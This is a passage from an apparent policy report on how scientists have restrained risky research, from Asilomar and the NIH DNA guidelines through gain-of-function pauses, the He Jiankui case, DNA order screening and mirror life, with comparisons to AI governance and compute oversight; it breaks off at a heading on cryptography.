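Physical containment uses barriers such as cabinets and airlocks. Biological containment, which the organisers considered more important, uses weakened bacteria and plasmids that can't easily move to other bacteria. When both are used, their effects multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one bacterium in a thousand gets out of the laboratory and one escaped bacterium in a million survives, so that only one in a billion does both. If one escaped bacterium in ten thousand survives instead, the danger is a hundred times greater, and the physical containment will not reveal the error. Grace reports that the weakened *E. coli* did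 turn out to be hardier than its designers had believed.

NIH's new advisory committee met immediately after the conference and adopted the recommendations as interim rules. NIH issued its own guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the Federal Register's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. They also ruled out, for the time being, deliberately releasing recombinant organisms into the environment.

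The guidelines required researchers to determine the level of physical and biological containment each experiment needed. A biosafety committee at the researcher's own institution oversaw compliance, and the institution filed an agreement with NIH covering the work. The national advisory committee reviewed new plasmids and host bacteria, and nobody could use them until the NIH director had certified them. A researcher who broke the rules could lose federal funding.

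The National Institutes of Health (1976) announced that the guidelines would apply to its laboratories, grantees and contractors. The Congressional Research Service (1982) explains that other federal agencies later agreed to require compliance from the researchers they funded, but that the guidelines never became law. Privately funded laboratories, including those of companies, were therefore free to ignore them. Grace found that companies followed them anyway, and more rigorously than most universities. Companies had more money to spend on safety, and Grace attributes their compliance to social pressure.

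By this point the arrangement was only partly self-governance. Scientists had organised the pause and supplied most of the ideas in the rules, but a government agency issued the rules and paid most of the people who had to follow them. This spared the biologists from having to invent their own sanction, which Maurer's tuna canners and dress designers had to do.

### The insulin plasmid

Within a year a prominent laboratory had broken the guidelines. Several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin, including one at UCSF and another at Harvard. Researchers in Boyer's laboratory had designed a new plasmid, pBR322, that was easier to use than existing ones and that they expected to be safer. In January 1977 the national committee approved it provisionally, pending more data, but the NIH director had not yet certified it. Boyer's laboratory heard about the approval by telephone from a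 meeting in Miami and passed the news to Axel Ullrich, a German researcher at UCSF who had been in the country for six months. Ullrich apparently didn't know that approval and certification were different, and started work with the plasmid.

Cook-Deegan writes in one passage that Ullrich and his colleagues learned of the mistake on 1 March, and in another that Ullrich had known since a laboratory meeting on 4 February. If the earlier date is right, the violation began as an honest misunderstanding but continued knowingly for about six weeks, during which Ullrich finished cloning the gene.

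On 19 March, after the head of the laboratory discussed the matter with NIH's deputy director, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. He then cloned the gene again with a different plasmid, which NIH certified in April. At a press conference in May, the laboratory's directors announced the first cloning of a mammalian gene and didn't mention the breach.

The public learned of it on 30 September, when a reporter for *Science* published the story. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) describes scientists in the field wondering how the San Francisco group had finished so fast under such strict rules, when a Harvard group was taking much longer on similar experiments. Rivals are well placed to notice such speed because they know how long the work should take.

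The university and NIH investigated, and neither punished anyone. The plasmid had been safer than the alternatives, and NIH had certified it in July. But the investigators may not have learned everything. In a later court case over the insulin patent, a federal judge relied on facts they had failed to uncover, though the university was still appealing when Cook-Deegan wrote.

In the spring of 1977 Congress was considering strict laws on recombinant DNA, and Cook-Deegan thinks that news of the breach might have led it to pass one. The threat of legislation thus gave biologists equally good reasons to obey the guidelines and to keep quiet about a colleague who had broken them.

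In 1980, Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, deliberately broke the rules. He put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, while a review committee at home was still considering his proposal. He had told both patients that the treatment would not involve recombinant DNA. Rumours spread among blood researchers until they reached a scientist at NIH, and NIH began asking questions. Cline gave up his position as a department chair and lost several grants. For three years, he had to attach the investigators' report to new grant applications.

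Cook-Deegan considers Cline's breach of the rules protecting patients much more serious than his breach of the DNA guidelines, so the penalty can't be attributed to the guidelines alone. Still, colleagues detected the violation and a funder punished it, the combination that looked most promising in the earlier calculation. Enforcement could also hurt researchers who had done nothing wrong. NIH held up Charles Thomas's recombinant DNA grants at Harvard for five months over missing paperwork before deciding that his laboratory had followed the rules.

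### Why the rules loosened

The political dispute continued after Asilomar. Over several years, members of Congress introduced sixteen bills to regulate the research. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, imposed its own moratorium and later set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. Fredrickson, director of NIH at the time, describes half a decade of recriminations and anxiety.

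No bill became law, and NIH relaxed the guidelines step by step. Researchers had found that organisms exchange genes in nature, so the new combinations were less unnatural than they had seemed. Laboratories around the world used the methods without an accident. The first cloned insulin and growth hormone genes drew attention to what the work could do for medicine, and biologists lobbied hard against legislation. The organisers of Asilomar had recommended starting with high standards and revising them as people learned more. NIH could revise its guidelines without asking Congress to amend a statute.

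The harmless outcome makes it hard to judge how good the precautions were. Grace observes that they would probably have helped if the danger had been real, but perhaps not enough. Suppose a dangerous organism would otherwise escape once a month and the rules halve that rate. If the organism causes stomach aches, the rules prevent half the harm, but if it destroys civilisation, they only delay that by about a month.

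It's also unclear whether the biologists would have stopped for good if the evidence had shown their research to be too dangerous. Their system looked for a level of precaution at which research could go ahead. They did leave a few experiments off limits, which is encouraging, but they gave up very little. Pausing for seven months and then resuming with better equipment is a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning a field.

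### The dissenters

James Watson signed the Berg letter but soon changed his mind about it. At Asilomar, Watson, Cohen and the Nobel Prize-winning geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against the organisers' document. Cohen and Boyer criticised the way the conference worked. Grace cites a book by Henry Bourne, who draws on their recollections to suggest that the atmosphere was so unpleasant that people were afraid to speak or vote honestly. If so, the biologists agreed less than the overwhelming vote suggests. The organisers also edited the statement after the vote, and declined to publish a dissenting working group's views at length.

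Cohen also complains that the public misunderstood the pause. The committee had said that the risks were unproven, but few people had ever seen scientists restrict their own research, and many reasoned that if the researchers themselves were worried, the danger must be horrific. Anyone organising a pause as a precaution is likely to meet the same reaction.

But there is some reason to distrust scientists who felt sure their work was safe. Berg, Watson and Maxine Singer, who helped organise Asilomar, all noticed that people tended to think their own experiments were safe but agreed that other people's might not be. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries about SV40 if they had threatened his own research. A list of experiments agreed in advance is useful partly because it takes the decision away from the person who most wants to go ahead.

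### What the agenda left out

The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda, but one working group still recommended a treaty against military uses. Sheldon Krimsky, whose history of the controversy Grace quotes, objects that participants considered only the experiments they wanted to do themselves, and ignored commercial uses and possible misuse. They also had little help from experts in public health or the environment, who might have seen the risks differently.

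Recombinant DNA was closer to commercial use than the Asilomar agenda suggested. In May 1974, two months before the Berg letter appeared, Stanford's licensing office called Cohen about patenting the method. Cohen was reluctant at first, but the two universities applied, and 461 licensees eventually used the patents. Boyer later cofounded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies.

*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) collects the political criticisms. The most important comes from the scholar Ben Hurlbut, who argues that the public should decide together what a technology is for, but that the Asilomar approach leaves that decision to people who stand to profit from the technology. Under this approach, experts define the problem and then tell everyone else whether there is anything to worry about.

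Berg and David Baltimore, another of the organisers, reply that the conference succeeded because they restricted it to scientific questions. They think the same method would fail for stem cells, where people disagree about morals rather than hazards. They are probably right that the restriction made agreement possible, since biologists could settle in four days which experiments needed a safety cabinet but not the ethics of altering human beings. But some of the excluded questions later came up in Cambridge and in Congress, where the biologists had much less control over the agenda.

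Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, are much more favorable. They credit the NIH guidelines with four decades of successful self-regulation, and praise the scientists involved for an unprecedented openness to other disciplines, the media and the public. The two sides are applying different standards. Inviting 16 reporters was remarkably open for a scientific meeting in 1975, but it was not an adequate way to represent the public.

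Many of the original organisers returned to Asilomar in 2000 for a 25th-anniversary meeting, this time with philosophers, historians, lawyers and officials. According to Blue and Hogan, the group concluded that the original model no longer suited new technologies. Opinions on biotechnology had hardened, and the fight over genetically modified food had shown that assurances about containment didn't answer people's other objections. Too many scientists now had a financial interest in the result. The group wanted a wider range of people involved before a technology came into use. That would answer some of the criticism that the process was undemocratic, but it would also make it harder to agree on anything as definite as the list in the Berg letter.

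### The AI Principles of 2017

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, invited AI researchers, company founders and scholars from other fields to the same conference centre. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* says the institute chose the venue deliberately. The participants produced 23 voluntary principles on research, ethics and values, and longer-term issues, which thousands of people and organisations have since signed.

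According to the principles, AI research should aim for beneficial rather than undirected intelligence, and AI should benefit and empower as many people as possible. Researchers and policy-makers should have a "constructive and healthy" exchange, and research teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth, so people should plan for it with matching care and resources. Under one principle, AI systems that improve or copy themselves should be subject to strict safety and control measures.

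That last principle comes closest to naming a kind of research to restrict, but it doesn't say which systems count or what the measures are. AI agents now do a good deal of the research at OpenAI, and reasonable people could disagree about whether this makes its models self-improving. Biologists reading the Berg letter could check an experiment against a list, whereas an AI company could sign all 23 principles and immediately begin its largest training run without clearly breaking any of them.

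The principles also had no equivalent of NIH behind them. Nobody had the job of interpreting them or checking whether signatories complied, and a company that ignored them would lose nothing except perhaps some goodwill. A biologist in 1976 usually needed a grant from an agency that wanted the guidelines followed. A funder could hardly have put the same pressure on the leading AI companies, which want the research done and pay for it themselves with money from investors and customers.

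Blue and Hogan read the principles as a way for the institute to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority. They also think an invitation-only meeting kept the public out, and that the process strengthened the industry's control over how governments regulate AI. They find many of the principles vague or inconsistent. The principle on personal data, for example, covers the data that people generate but not the data that others collect about them.

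The charge of vagueness is convincing. Blue and Hogan's claim that much of the conference was about getting around regulation is weaker, because the session on law they quote was about how to update legal systems and treaties to keep pace with AI. It's also hard to see how such loose principles could have given industry much control, unless governments accepted them in place of rules.

Their comparison of the timing is more informative. The biologists paused first, when the method was about a year old, and wrote rules for particular experiments during the pause. The Future of Life Institute began with general principles and did not call for a pause in training the most powerful models until March 2023, when companies were already selling the technology.

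## Biology after Asilomar: flu experiments, edited embryos, DNA orders and mirror life

The pause on recombinant DNA worked in a young field where most researchers depended on one American funder. Biology has since become larger and more commercial, and its tools keep getting cheaper. Biologists have tried to restrain their own research several times under these harder conditions, with mixed results.

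### A sixty-day pause that lasted a year

By 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't spread from person to person. Two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, altered the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Supporters thought the work would help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in nature. Critics feared that the altered virus would escape or that somebody would misuse the published method.

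The groups sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review them, although the board had no legal power over publication. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, describes how the board first recommended leaving out some details. In March 2012, after the papers were revised, it reversed that recommendation, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other.

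On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers had announced a voluntary 60-day pause. They would not do research leading to H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals, or experiments with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012), from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that Fouchier acknowledged the organisers were worried that governments might stop the research. NIH, which had sponsored both studies, said that it and other American agencies would also observe the pause.

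A World Health Organization meeting in February extended the pause until funders and regulators had worked out safety conditions. This was made easier by the fact that few researchers had to stop, while the rest of flu research carried on. *Freeze on mutant-flu research set to thaw* (Butler, 2012) reports that Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute concerned, said the pause affected only a handful of groups, most of them with NIH money.

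*Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013) ended the pause on 23 January 2013. The 40 signatories argued that they had explained the benefits of the research and that several countries had reviewed their safety rules. They also told colleagues not to restart work in countries that had not yet decided on conditions for it, including the United States, or American-funded work abroad.

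The pause lasted six times as long as planned, which is impressive for a voluntary agreement. But the people who declared it also decided when it was over, and their original letter had described the research as important. One signatory, the Italian flu researcher Ilaria Capua, signed the letter ending the pause even though she had asked in June 2012 whether such experiments should continue at all, and what would happen if 200 laboratories had these viruses in twenty years' time.

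Her question is a good one even if every laboratory is careful. If each had a 0.1% chance of an accidental release per year (an invented figure), the yearly chance of at least one release would be about 0.5% with five laboratories and 18% with 200. Safety rules that were good enough for the handful of groups in 2012 could be inadequate for a larger field, even if no one became less careful.

### Government rules and the researcher's own forecast

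In February 2013 the US health department adopted a framework for deciding whether to fund these experiments. Researchers had to satisfy seven conditions, including that the virus could arise naturally and that there was no safer way to answer the scientific question. Epstein calls the first of these two the "No Blue Sky" principle. Studying a virus that would never arise naturally offers little protection against disease and makes the laboratory the most likely source of an outbreak.

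In 2014 federal laboratories reported several safety lapses, none of which involved engineered pandemic viruses. The White House responded in October by halting funding for selected experiments on influenza and two coronavirus diseases. The health department resumed funding only in December 2017, after adopting a broader review system. One group of scientists wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until a proper risk assessment was complete, while another, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, argued that researchers could do the work safely.

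Over the next seven years the new system reviewed only four projects. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky part of a third, and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some of the 63 may have worked at the same place. Epstein finds neither explanation for the gap reassuring: either some respondents misunderstood the definition, or most of the relevant research was going unreviewed.

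One reason is that the review depended on a forecast. It covered work that somebody could "reasonably anticipate" would produce a dangerous pathogen, and some researchers objected that nobody can know the result of an experiment beforehand. Epstein replies that a rule meant to prevent a dangerous experiment has to rely on forecasts, because the result is known only after the experiment is done. That seems right, but the rule is then only as reliable as the person making the forecast, who is often the person who wants to do the experiment.

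NIH dealt with the same uncertainty differently in a grant for coronavirus research in Wuhan, China. If any of the engineered viruses grew more than ten times as well as the original, the researchers had to stop and report it. This rule relies less on prediction, but it detects a problem only after the laboratory has created it. Fauci and Senator Rand Paul later argued publicly over whether the grant meant NIH had funded "gain-of-function" research. Paul used the term for any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it for work that met the government's definition for special review.

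In May 2025 an executive order suspended federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research and called for new rules. The government missed the deadlines for those rules. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

The rules finally appeared in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a germ more harmful or easier to spread. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the policy replaces earlier rules built around a list of pathogens. Work that might fall under the ban must go to a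 new independent review body before it can be funded. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects flagged under the 2025 order would stay suspended until the review body existed and agencies had issued detailed guidance, which they had 120 days to do.

Researchers still judge their own proposals first, but now they do so in writing. Each year, the review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say their work is not dangerous. A violator can lose current funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years, whereas the San Francisco group that used an uncertified plasmid in 1977 lost nothing. If audits always exposed false statements, a researcher who made one would face up to a 25% chance of losing up to five years of funding, an expected loss of at most 1.25 years.

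The new rules have two large gaps. First, the executive branch can attach conditions to federal funding, but the government accepts that it would need a new statute to stop all privately funded work. Institutions with federal life-science funding must report their privately funded dangerous research every year, while those without such funding are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. Second, the ban does not cover purely computational research, such as designing a new biological agent with software, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. The White House plans to set up a group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet.

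Broad wording also has drawbacks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes a public statement in which the American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down the broad categories of research the policy defines would impede the country's ability to deal with infectious diseases. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules. The short list in the Berg letter was clear, but it couldn't cover a danger that nobody had thought of.

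### Sixty people who knew

CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA at chosen places, made it practical to edit human embryos. Most biologists thought nobody should yet start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, because the changes could pass to later generations and CRISPR sometimes cut DNA in the wrong place. In 2015, the first international summit on human gene editing declared it "irresponsible" to do so until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed on the use, according to *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs*.

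The norm was widely shared but not perfectly clear. Early in 2017 a committee of the American national academies concluded that trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it admitted were vague. In China, ethical principles from 2003 ruled out implanting a genetically modified embryo. But Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021) note in *Making sense of it all* that these principles weren't binding, and that China had no explicit, legally binding rules on editing the human genome.

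He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, knew the norm. In January 2017, at a small meeting in California, he told other researchers that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". Five weeks later he applied to a hospital for ethical approval to create gene-edited babies. He planned to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, in embryos from couples in which the man had the virus. Doctors can already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing the sperm, which the team also did.

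The journalist Jon Cohen (2019), in *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’*, found that the experiment was far from secret. Ryan Ferrell, a publicist who worked for He Jiankui, listed five dozen people outside the study who knew or suspected what was happening before the public did. Their reactions varied:

- Stephen Quake, a Stanford scientist who had supervised He Jiankui, discouraged the project and later advised him to get proper ethical approval. On hearing of the pregnancy, Quake wrote, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!"
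- Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, objected that the experiment risked the child's health for no real medical need. He asked not to be kept informed. Choi and Marchione (2019), in *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies*, report that he remained an adviser.
- William Hurlbut, a bioethicist at Stanford, tried to talk He Jiankui out of it.
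- Michael Deem, his former doctoral adviser, and Yu Jun, a prominent Chinese geneticist, attended a meeting at which couples discussed consent. Yu told Cohen that he hadn't known about the plan to implant edited embryos. Deem's lawyers said he had not met anyone whose embryos were edited.

As Chen and colleagues observe, no one in the circle made the project public. A reporter for *MIT Technology Review* did so in November 2018, after finding descriptions that He Jiankui had posted in an official Chinese clinical trial registry. Twin girls had been born the month before, and another woman was pregnant.

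The silence is striking for a group of sixty. If each person had an independent 5% chance of alerting the authorities or the press, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. Even at 1% each, it is 45%. Some of the sixty only had suspicions, and others learned too late to prevent the pregnancy. Their decisions were probably not independent either, since each could see that better-placed people had kept quiet, and many had reasons to stay on good terms with He Jiankui.

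They may also not have known whom to tell. Hurlbut told Cohen that people "weren't clear what to do". Schaefer, Labude and colleagues (2020) proposed a remedy in *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed*. A reporting channel would help a hesitant colleague, but not one who thinks, as Yu put it to Cohen, that what happened in the room was none of his business.

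David Baltimore, who had helped to organise Asilomar, co-chaired the summit in Hong Kong where He Jiankui defended the experiment. Baltimore called the affair a failure of self-regulation and blamed a lack of transparency. Cohen's investigation suggests that this was at most half the problem, since many scientists had been told about the experiment. *Governing with public engagement* quotes another of Baltimore's remarks, "we had no authority to stop him", which better identifies the problem.

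The Chinese state did have the authority to punish He Jiankui. On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two collaborators received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. According to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019), the team had forged an ethics certificate and recruited eight couples, and three edited babies had been born by then. The court convicted the three men of practising medicine illegally, because none of them was a qualified doctor. A licensed doctor with genuine hospital approval would have been harder to prosecute on the same charge.

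He Jiankui also lost his university post and control of his company. But a penalty deters people only if they expect it, and he seems to have expected fame. Chen and colleagues point out that Chinese science policy and media rewarded "world firsts". The website of the *People's Daily*, a leading state newspaper, published an article celebrating the babies as a historic breakthrough, then deleted it after foreign scientists condemned the work. In terms of the two-laboratory games, he seems to have expected a payoff above 4 for breaking the norm.

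### Checking DNA orders

Biologists can now send a gene's sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it to them, so they no longer have to extract the gene from an organism. These companies are natural gatekeepers because they see what a laboratory has ordered before it receives the DNA.

A company can check both the DNA sequence and the customer. It compares the sequence with databases of known genes. If the closest match comes from a dangerous organism, a biologist looks at what the gene does, since harmless and dangerous organisms share many genes. The company may accept an order from an established vaccine laboratory that it would refuse from a stranger with a private address.

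In 2009 two industry groups, the International Association Synthetic Biology and the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, each published a standard based on these checks. Pressure from large drug companies helped, as did the small number of suppliers, four of which then had 80% of the market. The American government later issued its own guidance, which Loke describes as weaker than either private standard.

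Screening is fairly cheap but not free. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year, of which one is dangerous, and its software flags 1% of the harmless ones. Its biologists then have to investigate about 1,000 false alarms along with the real one. At $100 each, that costs about $100,000, or $1 an order. The delay and the awkward questions for honest customers may be a bigger problem than the expense. A competitor that doesn't screen can promise faster delivery and never has to turn away a sale, while the harm from a dangerous order would fall mostly on other people.

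Screening that covers 80% of the market works well against careless customers, since somebody who picks a supplier at random has an 80% chance of being checked. But a person who wants to avoid screening will choose a supplier that doesn't do it. In the tuna scheme, a low-standard supplier could not find enough other customers to stay in business. DNA suppliers can sell to thousands of small laboratories that care mostly about price and speed, so pressure from a few big drug companies doesn't eliminate the unscreened fifth of the market.

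Emily Leproust, the head of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, has said that the vast majority of suppliers are good actors but some are not. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), a briefing from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), quotes her in support of compulsory screening. ARI estimates that about 100,000 people worldwide could already engineer pandemic viruses. That figure is hard to check, but even if it were much smaller, there would be too many such people to rely on each one's conscience.

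In early 2026 American law still did not generally require suppliers to screen DNA orders. The executive order of May 2025 asked for a strategy to extend screening beyond federally funded research, according to Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. On 29 January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules. Suppliers would have to screen orders, verify customers and submit to audits, including deliberate attempts to get past their screening. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* puts the maximum civil penalties at $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations. As of April, the American Institute of Physics's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation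 Act of 2026* (2026) listed no action on the bill after its introduction.

California is considering a similar law. The Scientist's opinion article *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* welcomes that but warns that buyers can easily get around a patchwork of state rules. It also argues that compulsory screening won't be enough unless the technology improves. AI can help someone redesign a sequence so it no longer resembles a known danger, and a buyer can split an order into harmless-looking pieces. The Senate bill would have suppliers support a way to detect split orders without revealing customers' secrets to each other.

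Voluntary screening standards can create support for a law requiring screening, because companies that already screen have a commercial reason to want their competitors to bear the same costs.

### Checking who rents computers

Cloud providers, which rent out computers over the internet, are in a similar position to DNA manufacturers. They could check the customer by confirming who is paying and who will use the machines. They could also check the order by looking at how many chips the customer wants, for how long, and how the chips communicate. This second check is weaker than checking a DNA order, because a DNA company has to read the sequence to make it, while a cloud provider can run a program without knowing what it does.

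A compute provider may need to know little about a customer's work to spot a frontier training run, because the order is so large. A run as large as Grok 4's would occupy 195,000 chips for 100 days and cost about $940 million to rent. Very few customers place orders that large, so asking each of them what the order is for would take little effort and inconvenience hardly anyone. DNA companies can't rely on size in this way, because a dangerous order may be no larger than a harmless one.

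Splitting an order also helps a compute customer less than a DNA customer. Someone who splits a DNA order among several suppliers may get past all of them with small, ordinary purchases. Someone who splits the training run among twenty cloud providers still has to rent nearly 10,000 chips from each, and all twenty could be required to report customers of that size to one place. But these checks would not catch a person who rents 14 chips to run a downloaded model, because that person looks like the many other small customers.

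It's less clear who would make cloud providers screen their customers. Drug companies could demand screening from DNA suppliers because they had reputations to protect and nothing to fear from the checks. The biggest buyers of AI compute are AI developers, who would be the ones being checked. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop their own models, so each would be checking its competitors and itself. Private pressure therefore looks weaker here than in the DNA industry, where part of the market still went unscreened.

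### Giving up mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right gloves, but life uses only one form of each. Chemists can make some of the mirror versions, which could be useful as drugs because they last longer in the body. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell built from mirror molecules.

For some years this seemed like an exciting goal. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* describes a meeting in February 2019 at which about thirty synthetic biologists and ethicists looked for bold ideas for the US National Science Foundation to fund. Mirror bacteria were among their favourites. Most scientists who had thought about it assumed that mirror organisms would barely interact with ordinary life and so would be harmless.

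On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that this assumption was probably wrong. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium, and organisms that normally eat bacteria might leave it alone too. If it escaped, it could spread through people, animals and plants. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, and published a supporting 299-page technical report. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, "unless compelling evidence emerges" (quoted by GMWatch) that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

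Asilomar's organisers asked how to do risky experiments safely, whereas the mirror-life group asked colleagues to give up the goal of creating mirror bacteria. Some of the group's members had been pursuing that goal themselves. It's encouraging that they changed their minds, because an earlier generation of biologists tended to think that only other people's experiments were dangerous. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the group doesn't believe anyone is now actively trying to create mirror bacteria.

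Funders and institutions have since taken up the recommendation:

- The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms, according to ECOticias, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.
- Scientists discussed the subject at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester in 2025. The US National Academies held a workshop, whose proceedings appeared as National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).
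- The U.S. Government put the creation of mirror organisms under its July 2026 funding ban, with the same penalties as for dangerous work on viruses.

That is fast for a technology that doesn't exist yet. Mirror bacteria were also unusually easy to give up. The *Science* paper said that one was probably at least a decade away, and *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a forum post, calls the field minor and poorly funded. No company sold anything that depended on mirror bacteria. Researchers have lost one distant goal but can continue most of the useful work, including work on mirror molecules for medicine. This is close to the narrow relinquishment Kurzweil recommended in 2000.

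Decisions about the research that leads toward a mirror cell are harder. Researchers who make mirror enzymes and those trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch both have good reasons for their work, but together their results could make a mirror cell possible. According to BBC Science Focus, the UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing. Preventing that dangerous outcome may eventually require restrictions on useful research, and the scientists affected will have more to lose.

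The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, then moving to stronger government action. The National Academies published slides that raise the possibility of monitoring who buys mirror-image pieces of DNA. Few people need these now, so suppliers could start checking customers before the market grows, which companies selling ordinary DNA didn't manage to do.

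Nobody can make a mirror cell yet, so the lack of breaches is weak evidence that the norm will hold. The norm would be much less secure if a few hundred laboratories could make mirror cells and one scientist remained convinced that they were harmless.

### Detection and sanction compared

| Episode | Who could notice a breach | What a breach would cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H5N1 pause, 2012–13 | NIH and a handful of rival groups | Standing with colleagues, and probably NIH funding |
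| Edited babies, 2018 | About sixty colleagues and associates | Disapproval beforehand, then job loss and prison after the births |
| DNA screening since 2009 | Large customers who ask about it | The business of those customers, if the supplier has any |
| Mirror life since 2024 | Funders, and perhaps suppliers of mirror DNA | Funding, including up to five years of federal money |

Colleagues knew about He Jiankui's embryo experiment earlier and in more detail than any inspector was likely to, and several told him privately that it was a bad idea. Detection was not enough to protect the embryos, because none of these colleagues could penalize him and apparently nobody told anyone who could.

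Funders do better because they learn about an experiment before it happens and can refuse to pay for it. They were important in the flu pause and with mirror life. But they rely on the researcher's description of the experiment, and the four reviews in seven years suggest that this can miss a lot. DNA suppliers have better information, because a customer can lie about the purpose of an order but has to give the real sequence to receive the DNA.

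The growth of the field weakens all of these arrangements, but some more than others. One large funder can still restrain many laboratories if they need its money, and a law can bind every supplier in a country, but a norm that depends on personal acquaintance gets weaker as more strangers acquire the tools. He Jiankui was a newcomer who had published little on gene editing. He funded his work with local government support and wealth from his own companies, so the leaders of the field could withhold only their approval.

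## Cryptography: asking researchers to submit papers for review

Cryptography is the case in this report that most resembles AI research done by small teams. Funders and DNA suppliers can restrain biologists, who need money and materials, but cryptographers, who design codes to keep messages secret, need only mathematics and an ordinary computer. When American academics began publishing results in the 1970s that their government wanted held back, officials had no materials to control or special laboratories to inspect.

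### A cipher anyone could use

For decades the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the American government's own, had nearly all the country's expertise in codes. Those codes also had a practical problem, because two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange secret messages.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way around this. In public-key cryptography each person has two keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key will decrypt it. The next year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a practical method, now called RSA. It works like this with very small numbers:

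1. The recipient multiplies two prime numbers, 2 and 11, to get 22, and publishes 22 along with an exponent, 3.
2. The recipient calculates (2 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 10 and looks for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 10. The number 7 works, and it stays private.
3. To send the number 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 22 and sends the remainder, 20.
4. The recipient calculates 20⁷ = 1,280,000,000, divides by 22 and gets a remainder of 4, the original message.

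An eavesdropper who could factor 22 into 2 and 11 could also find the 7. Factoring 22 is easy, but nobody knew a fast way to factor the product when each prime had a hundred digits.

The idea spread quickly. *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, and its inventors offered a technical report to anyone who mailed them a stamped envelope. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who interviewed several of the people involved for Stanford's alumni magazine, reports that 7,000 people asked for one.

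The NSA had already missed a chance to interfere. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, had sent the NSA Rivest's grant proposal for comment, and the agency had approved it. According to the NSA's internal history, the proposal was worded so generally that the reviewers didn't notice the threat. They probably knew more about codes than anyone else in the world, but they couldn't tell from the proposal what the research would produce.

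### The letter and the secrecy orders

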